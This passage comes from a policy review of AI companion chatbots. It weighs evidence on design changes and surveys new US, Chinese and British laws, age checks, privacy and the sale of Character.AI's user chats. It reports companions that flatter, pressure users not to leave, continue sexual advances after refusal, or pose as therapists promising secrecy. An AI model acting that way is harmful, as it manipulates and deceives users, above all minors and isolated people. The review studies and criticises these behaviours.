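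A provider could test this without much difficulty by randomly assigning adult users to no reminders, timed reminders, or honest answers when the subject comes up, then comparing dependence and distress over several months. Until then, the case for timed reminders rests on a theory that the available evidence mostly contradicts. A short notice at sign-up is still reasonable because it adds almost no burden and a few people may not know.

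### Breaks and time limits

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that some teenagers already want to cut down and ask one another how to stop. In the newer posts Namvarpour and colleagues collected, one user had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. The second case suggests that strict limits are risky, since a lockout would feel much the same as an outage. The study favors gentle suggestions within the conversation, an approach that has had some success on social media, and notes experts' concern that abruptly removing a chatbot can harm teenagers who rely on it every day.

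Two large trials suggest that less use would do some good, although neither tested a limit inside a companion app. Zhao and colleagues found slightly less loneliness among people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and left the others to carry on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed.

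This trial had 12,365 participants, many more than the earlier trials on loneliness. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that people assigned to AI conversations enjoyed them, but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested that talking to an AI might prolong brooding and make people slightly less inclined to call somebody.

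The trial is strong evidence against prescribing such conversations to the general public. It is weaker evidence about people who chose a companion for themselves. A study this large can also detect effects too small for people to notice in their own lives. The trial doesn't show that cutting heavy users off after an hour would reverse the harm, and some of them would probably open another app.

### Less warmth and less flattery

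Several worries about companions, including deception and dependence, would ease if the machines behaved less like people. Kirk and colleagues have tested this the most carefully so far. In Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, they found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences, and showing a growing interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern while the model wrote its replies, producing five versions that ranged from very cold (−1) to very warm (+1), with the ordinary model at 0.

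They randomly assigned 2,026 British adults to one of the versions for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. These are the differences between the warm and cold versions, measured on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Warm compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher |
| How likeable the AI was | 7.4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
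| How engaging the AI was | 5.4 points higher |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 points higher |
| Willingness to share personal information | 2.5 points higher |
| How helpful the AI was | No significant difference |

Making a chatbot colder reduces attachment without making the chatbot less helpful. People liked the cold versions less, but the gap in engagement shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth, partly because people got used to the warmth and partly because they came to like the cold versions more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and it rose faster with the warm versions. A company that picks its model from first impressions will therefore overestimate how much its customers will enjoy the warmth later, and may miss the attachment building up. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health.

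Liking and attachment both peaked with moderately warm versions, while the most intense one put people off. Toning down a gushing companion slightly could therefore make users more attached to it. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.27 on their scale, which may be close to the peak. To reduce attachment, a company would probably have to tone its companion down well past the point customers like best, which few companies will do voluntarily.

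The participants weren't in love with the model, and half of them were assigned to talk about politics. Someone who has chosen a chatbot as a romantic partner might be hurt if it suddenly became less warm, as Replika's users were. It would be kinder to give new users a less warm companion from the start than to change an existing one.

Flattery needs to be tested separately from warmth, because a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything, or cold and still agree. OpenAI described its GPT-4o model as "overly flattering or agreeable", and *Large Language Lovers* suggests this may have deepened relationships more than the company intended. INTIMA counts agreement with the user, even against common norms, among the behaviours that reinforce companionship, so developers can at least measure it. A less flattering companion would partly answer the complaint that companions train people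 to expect a partner who never disagrees, but whether it would make users less entitled or less dependent is unknown.

### Prompts toward human contact

The last proposal is for the companion to encourage its user to reconnect with other people, for example by asking whether he has called his sister. It is supported by the fear that companions will replace human relationships and by Li's trial, described by UBC, in which a fellow student relieved loneliness better than a chatbot did. But the researchers in that trial supplied the fellow student, whereas a user prompted by a companion would have to reach out to someone himself. Nobody has published a trial of whether users follow such prompts.

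Some users will have nobody to call. *From Reliance to Overreliance* found that confiding in an AI could make people more aware that they lacked similar support in real life. A cheerful suggestion to see friends might make that worse, and could sound like the brush-off that Earp and colleagues imagined. Offering to introduce them to someone would probably work better than advice. An app with millions of users could connect two lonely people who both wanted to meet someone, much as Li's team did, although it would have to screen for safety and might lose both as customers.

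### How well tested each change is

In this table, "randomised comparison" means researchers randomly assigned people to a version with or without the change. "Observation" means they watched what happened without clearly random assignment, and "argued only" means nobody has tested the change itself on users.

| Change | Grade | Closest evidence | Side effect or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less humanlike warmth | Randomised comparison | Less attachment with cold versions (Kirk and colleagues) | A small reduction might increase attachment |
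| Leaving without pressure | Randomised comparison | Shorter stays after a neutral goodbye (De Freitas and colleagues) | Covers one conversation only |
| Removing sexual content | Observation | Fewer complaints about advances on Replika | Grief among attached users |
| Declining abuse | Observation | Repeat offences fell from 92% to under 50% when the chatbot also changed the subject (Li and colleagues) | Voice assistant in 2020; no data on how users treat people |
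| Timed reminders | Argued only | 98% of people without a label already knew (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) | Might distress isolated users |
| Breaks and time limits | Argued only | Personal AI conversations made people lonelier (Fréget and colleagues) | A lockout may cause panic or a switch to another app |
| Prompts toward human contact | Argued only | Texting a student beat texting a chatbot (UBC) | May hurt people who have nobody |
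| Less flattery | Argued only | Developers can measure it (*INTIMA*) | No data on users |
| Matching the user's intimacy | Argued only | Chatbots mostly follow instructions about behaviour (*CompanionSim*) | Could follow users into more extreme content |
| Less stereotyped personas | Argued only | Users seek out dominant characters (Kieserman and colleagues) | Users can write their own |

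## Laws on companion chatbots and the arguments behind them

Legislators began requiring several of these design changes before anyone had tested them on companion users. The sex robot debate had produced three policy ideas. Some statements from Richardson's campaign came close to demanding a ban, and Gutiu proposed design rules and civil claims against makers. All three ideas now appear in laws on companion chatbots. Gutiu wanted to protect women from what men might learn from sex robots, whereas the new laws mainly protect the chatbots' users, above all children.

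### What twelve American states require

By September 1, 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), who compared the laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, some only at the start and others repeatedly. Washington's law also forbids a chatbot to present itself as human to people of any age. Disclosure addresses the worry about deception that Sparrow raised over robot dogs.

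All twelve also require a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. Oregon's law requires a further response, based on clinical best practice, if someone keeps expressing such thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to a crisis service. The sex robot debate has no equivalent, since nobody expected a doll to notice its owner's despair.

Ten of the twelve had extra rules for minors, typically requiring reasonable measures to block explicit content, prevent tactics such as rewards for chatting more, and give parents some control. Most of these rules apply only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Connecticut instead forbids offering a minor a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. This test is hard to meet because a language model can write almost anything.

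Several of the laws also bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado's extends this to dietitians and lawyers. The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to regulators in every state, had already argued against such impersonation. A licence means that somebody has checked a therapist's training and can punish a breach of confidence, but a character that calls itself a therapist invites the same trust without either safeguard.

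### California: from notices to design

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), in October 2025. The law is fairly modest. A company must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a suicide protocol. For users it knows are minors, it must also send a reminder every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images.

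Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The right isn't limited to users, so a woman could in principle sue over her husband's chatbot. But she would have to show that a missing notice or suicide protocol caused her injury, and these are rarely why a marriage ends. Gutiu's similar proposal would have let her sue over the product's effect on the marriage.

Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on September 10, 2026. It makes companies either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. From July 2027, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that admit children to set these defaults, which only a parent can change:

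- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to have feelings, simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. A company would probably break this law if its companion begged a 17-year-old not to log off, but the law would allow this with an 18-year-old whose age the company had checked.

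A child who suffers actual harm can sue, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

Adam's Law also requires independent audits. The first are due by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The audits will therefore cover the biggest general assistants first and probably miss most dedicated companion apps before 2032. An earlier version of SB 243 also required audits, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, but the enacted version did not.

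Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but most of the replacements start in July. This looks like a mistake, because unless another law covers those six months, California will have weaker rules for children during that time than it had in 2026.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York went further in S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, including general assistants. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not provide to under-18s:

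1. suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
2. implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. offering personal opinions or making emotional appeals
4. flattery
5. raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they wrote
6. using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
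7. deceiving minors about its being a machine without feelings
8. any other simulation of companionship, or deception of minors, that the attorney general identifies in regulations
9. promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
10. encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
11. putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails
12. sexually explicit material

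Much of this list targets companionship itself, even when the conversation is harmless. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she is dreading an exam, and on Tuesday it asks whether she is still worried, the question probably breaks two rules, because it uses personal information from an earlier session and raises her feelings unprompted. A human friend who forgot to ask would seem cold, but remembering and asking are also how a companion chatbot persuades a child that it cares about her, which it presumably doesn't.

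The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't give families a right to sue.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Marc Levy (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the New York bill "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Steyer's organisation helped develop the bill, so this is partly self-praise. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it hard to distinguish ordinary responsiveness from a violation.

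In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring and accessibility tools that posed none of the risks of companion chatbots. The final version exempts chatbots for customer service and technical or research help, but only if they can't respond on anything else. A homework tutor that also chats could still be covered, and a drama class that interviews a chatbot playing Juliet might break the first rule.

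### China and Britain

China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, treat an adult's dependence on a companion as a problem in itself. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a complete Japanese translation of them. Providers may not cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence and damage real relationships, and may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. They must remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop rather than keep talking to hold them back. This requirement directly addresses the attempts to prolong goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Minors may not have a virtual partner or relative.

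Sixth Tone reports that the law professor Zhang Linghan defended the rules to Chinese media by arguing that emotional investment in these services easily leads to dependence and a decline in social skills. Gutiu had similar fears about sex robots. Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) contrasts a draft of the rules with the earlier New York and California laws. In her account, the American laws leave intimacy with an AI to the user's judgement and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach starts from the user's vulnerability. China's approach also gives the government far more control over content. The article that forbids inducing dependence also bans pornography, subversion and "historical nihilism".

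Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down their user-made personas on the day the rules took effect, after ten days' notice. The rules don't forbid custom characters for adults. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the largest fine at about $30,000, so the companies were probably more worried about an order to stop the service. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes users mourning characters modelled on dead relatives and partners. The rules were meant to prevent dependence, but the shutdowns hurt some of the most dependent users and didn't necessarily end their dependence, since Doubao's owner directed people to its separate companion app and smaller apps kept running.

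Britain's plans are narrower. The Online Safety Act already covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content, but not standalone chatbots that only talk to one person. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on closing this gap, open until January 26, 2027. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and the regulator Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. This would partly meet the proposals of McGlynn and colleagues, who also wanted to make dangerous deployment a crime. Because the plan concerns only illegal content, it would not cover a companion that makes an adult feel guilty for leaving.

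### Which arguments became law

| Duty | Where it applies | Argument it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the companion is an AI | Twelve states; China | Its comfort depends on deception |
| Respond to signs of suicide | Twelve states; China | Hardly discussed for sex robots |
| No romance with minors | California, New York, China | Young people need extra protection |
| No pressure to keep chatting | California for minors; China for everyone | Companions override the user's refusal |
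| Less flattery | California and New York for minors; China for everyone, if it induces dependence | Companions create dependence |
| No selling or passing on chats | California for minors; China for everyone without consent | Hardly discussed for sex robots |
| Personas that don't demean women | None of the texts from California, New York and China | Objectification |
| Characters whose refusals hold | None of the texts from California, New York and China | Simulated consent |

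Legislators acted on manipulation and harm to minors but did almost nothing about objectification and consent norms among adults. The state-law duties that Tobey and colleagues describe cover neither subject. Adam's Law comes closest because it requires companies to assess the risk of unlawful discrimination against children, which might conceivably cover a demeaning persona. China's ban on pornography restricts adults too, but nothing in the rules connects the ban to how companions portray women.

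The reasons legislators gave fit this pattern. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Judiciary Committee accepts that companions can comfort people but warns of harm "especially for child users". According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the New York bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide, and the state Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Supporters of a bill about how adults' private fantasies portray women could not point to a victim like Raine, and the bill would divide legislators who agree about protecting children.

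The priorities are also defensible on the evidence. Nobody has shown that companions make men treat women worse, while a child whose chatbot encourages her to hurt herself is in danger whatever the average effect. But this doesn't excuse the lack of protection for adults who say no. If a companion keeps making sexual advances after an adult tells it to stop, as Replika's reviewers described, SB 243 offers no remedy for the advances themselves. A rule against continuing after a refusal wouldn't depend on any theory about what companions symbolize, and it needn't restrict fantasies that users choose.

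General consumer law may fill part of the gap. In January 2026 Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reports that the state accused the company of manipulating users and drawing out their most private thoughts. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. Federal regulators moved more slowly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companions, but Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action nearly a year later.

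### Whether age checks and notices work

Most of these protections depend on knowing who is a child, yet there seems to be no published test of whether age checks keep children away from companion chatbots. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how California's age checks will work. Phones and computers collect an age when someone sets up an account, then pass an age bracket to each app. The bracket can only be as accurate as the age entered. If no age bracket is available, as on many websites, companies must use other methods. Draft regulations allow facial age estimation, government ID, or cryptographic proof that someone is an adult, but not a user's own statement.

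Minors in China get round age checks by registering with an adult's ID or phone number, according to Just Security, even though the country's national ID system should make such checks easy. Children in countries without such a system face even fewer obstacles.

Errors also affect adults. If a hypothetical app has 100,000 users, 10,000 of them minors, a facial age check that misjudges 5% of each group would admit 500 minors and turn away 4,500 adults, who would have to show ID or give up. A stricter check would keep out more minors but also turn away more adults.

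The evidence on disclosure is better but not encouraging. In the experiment on persuasion, almost everybody knew without a label that they were talking to a chatbot, so a notice telling them can't do much. Crisis procedures may do more, but the figures California will collect from July 2027 won't show whether they do, because companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued, not whether anyone got help. The audits under Adam's Law should be more informative, since auditors must record how companies tested their safeguards, but the public will see only a high-level summary.

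### Privacy, free speech and adults' choices

Age checks meant to protect children also apply to adults, who may not want a record that they tried to use a romantic chatbot. New York's law deals with this concern in a reasonable way. Companies must offer at least one method that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to them. They must also normally delete the information immediately after the check, which prevents hackers from stealing it from them later.

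Crisis rules pose a harder privacy problem because companies have to monitor intimate conversations for signs of danger. In some serious cases, Adam's Law requires them to keep the relevant chats for at least three years. It also lets them alert a parent, which could frighten a gay teenager who has come out only to the chatbot. The law partly addresses this risk. When a threat is imminent, a company can connect the child to a crisis line instead, and if it does alert a parent, it must tell the child and must not put the child at risk of serious harm.

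Free speech is the most serious objection to New York's list. If a 17-year-old asks a chatbot what it thinks of a poem, the law forbids it to give a personal opinion, even though she requested one. Laws that restrict lawful speech because of its content are always vulnerable to legal challenge in America. Supporters can reply that a chatbot has no opinions to suppress, and that the law regulates a product sold to children. But the teenager still has an interest in reading the answer, and it is hard to see how it would harm her. California's rules on time limits and notifications are easier to defend because they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

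Compliance could be difficult too. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that a chatbot's human-likeness comes mainly from its language and can appear without anyone designing it. Developers may be unable to remove it completely. California's requirement of reasonable measures allows for this, but New York prohibits the result itself.

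Teo and colleagues also defend adults' use of companions. They argue that living autonomously includes seeking connection and working out who one is, and that most documented interactions are harmless. This is a good reason not to ban companions for adults, and the users who lost theirs in China would presumably agree. But it gives little support for allowing manipulation, because a companion that keeps someone from leaving interferes with the choice that autonomy protects. China's rule on exits is therefore more consistent with adults' autonomy than its broad rule on dependence, which leaves officials and companies to judge when a person's affection has gone too far.

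### The sale of Character.AI

A sex doll keeps no record of what its owner says to it. Danaher wanted researchers to follow early robot users under strict privacy rules, but the sex robot debate hardly considered that a company might go bankrupt and sell years of users' intimate conversations to pay its creditors.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that its models, training data and users' private conversations went up for sale or licence. The chats included those from 2.1 million minors' accounts, and the opening deal of $10 million put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that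 the only bidder the company had disclosed was formed a day before it was selected.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They said the company had promised never to sell users' data, and they asked the bankruptcy court to change the terms of the auction, due on December 1. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, as saying that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears". Some characters had also made promises. Jones quotes one that posed as a therapist and told a tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me". The chatbot had no will, so it could not commit to confidentiality any more than a sex robot can consent, and no licensing board could enforce the promise.

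The new American laws would have changed little for adults who had confided in the same characters. From July 2027, Adam's Law bans the sale of children's personal information but not adults'. China's rules protect adults better, since providers generally need explicit consent to pass on anyone's chats and must let users copy or delete them.

However, under a blanket ban on transferring chats, a buyer would receive the characters without the conversations. Users might then no longer recognize their companions, because a companion's memory of its user is part of what makes it that companion. Asking each user whether to transfer or delete their chats would respect both wishes, but it wouldn't settle what happens to a model already trained on those chats, since deleting a conversation doesn't remove what the model has learned from it. New York can order such models destroyed only when a company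 has broken that state's law. Before the auction, Jones argued that the court should pause the sale to find out how Character.AI built its models and whether it had any right to the data.
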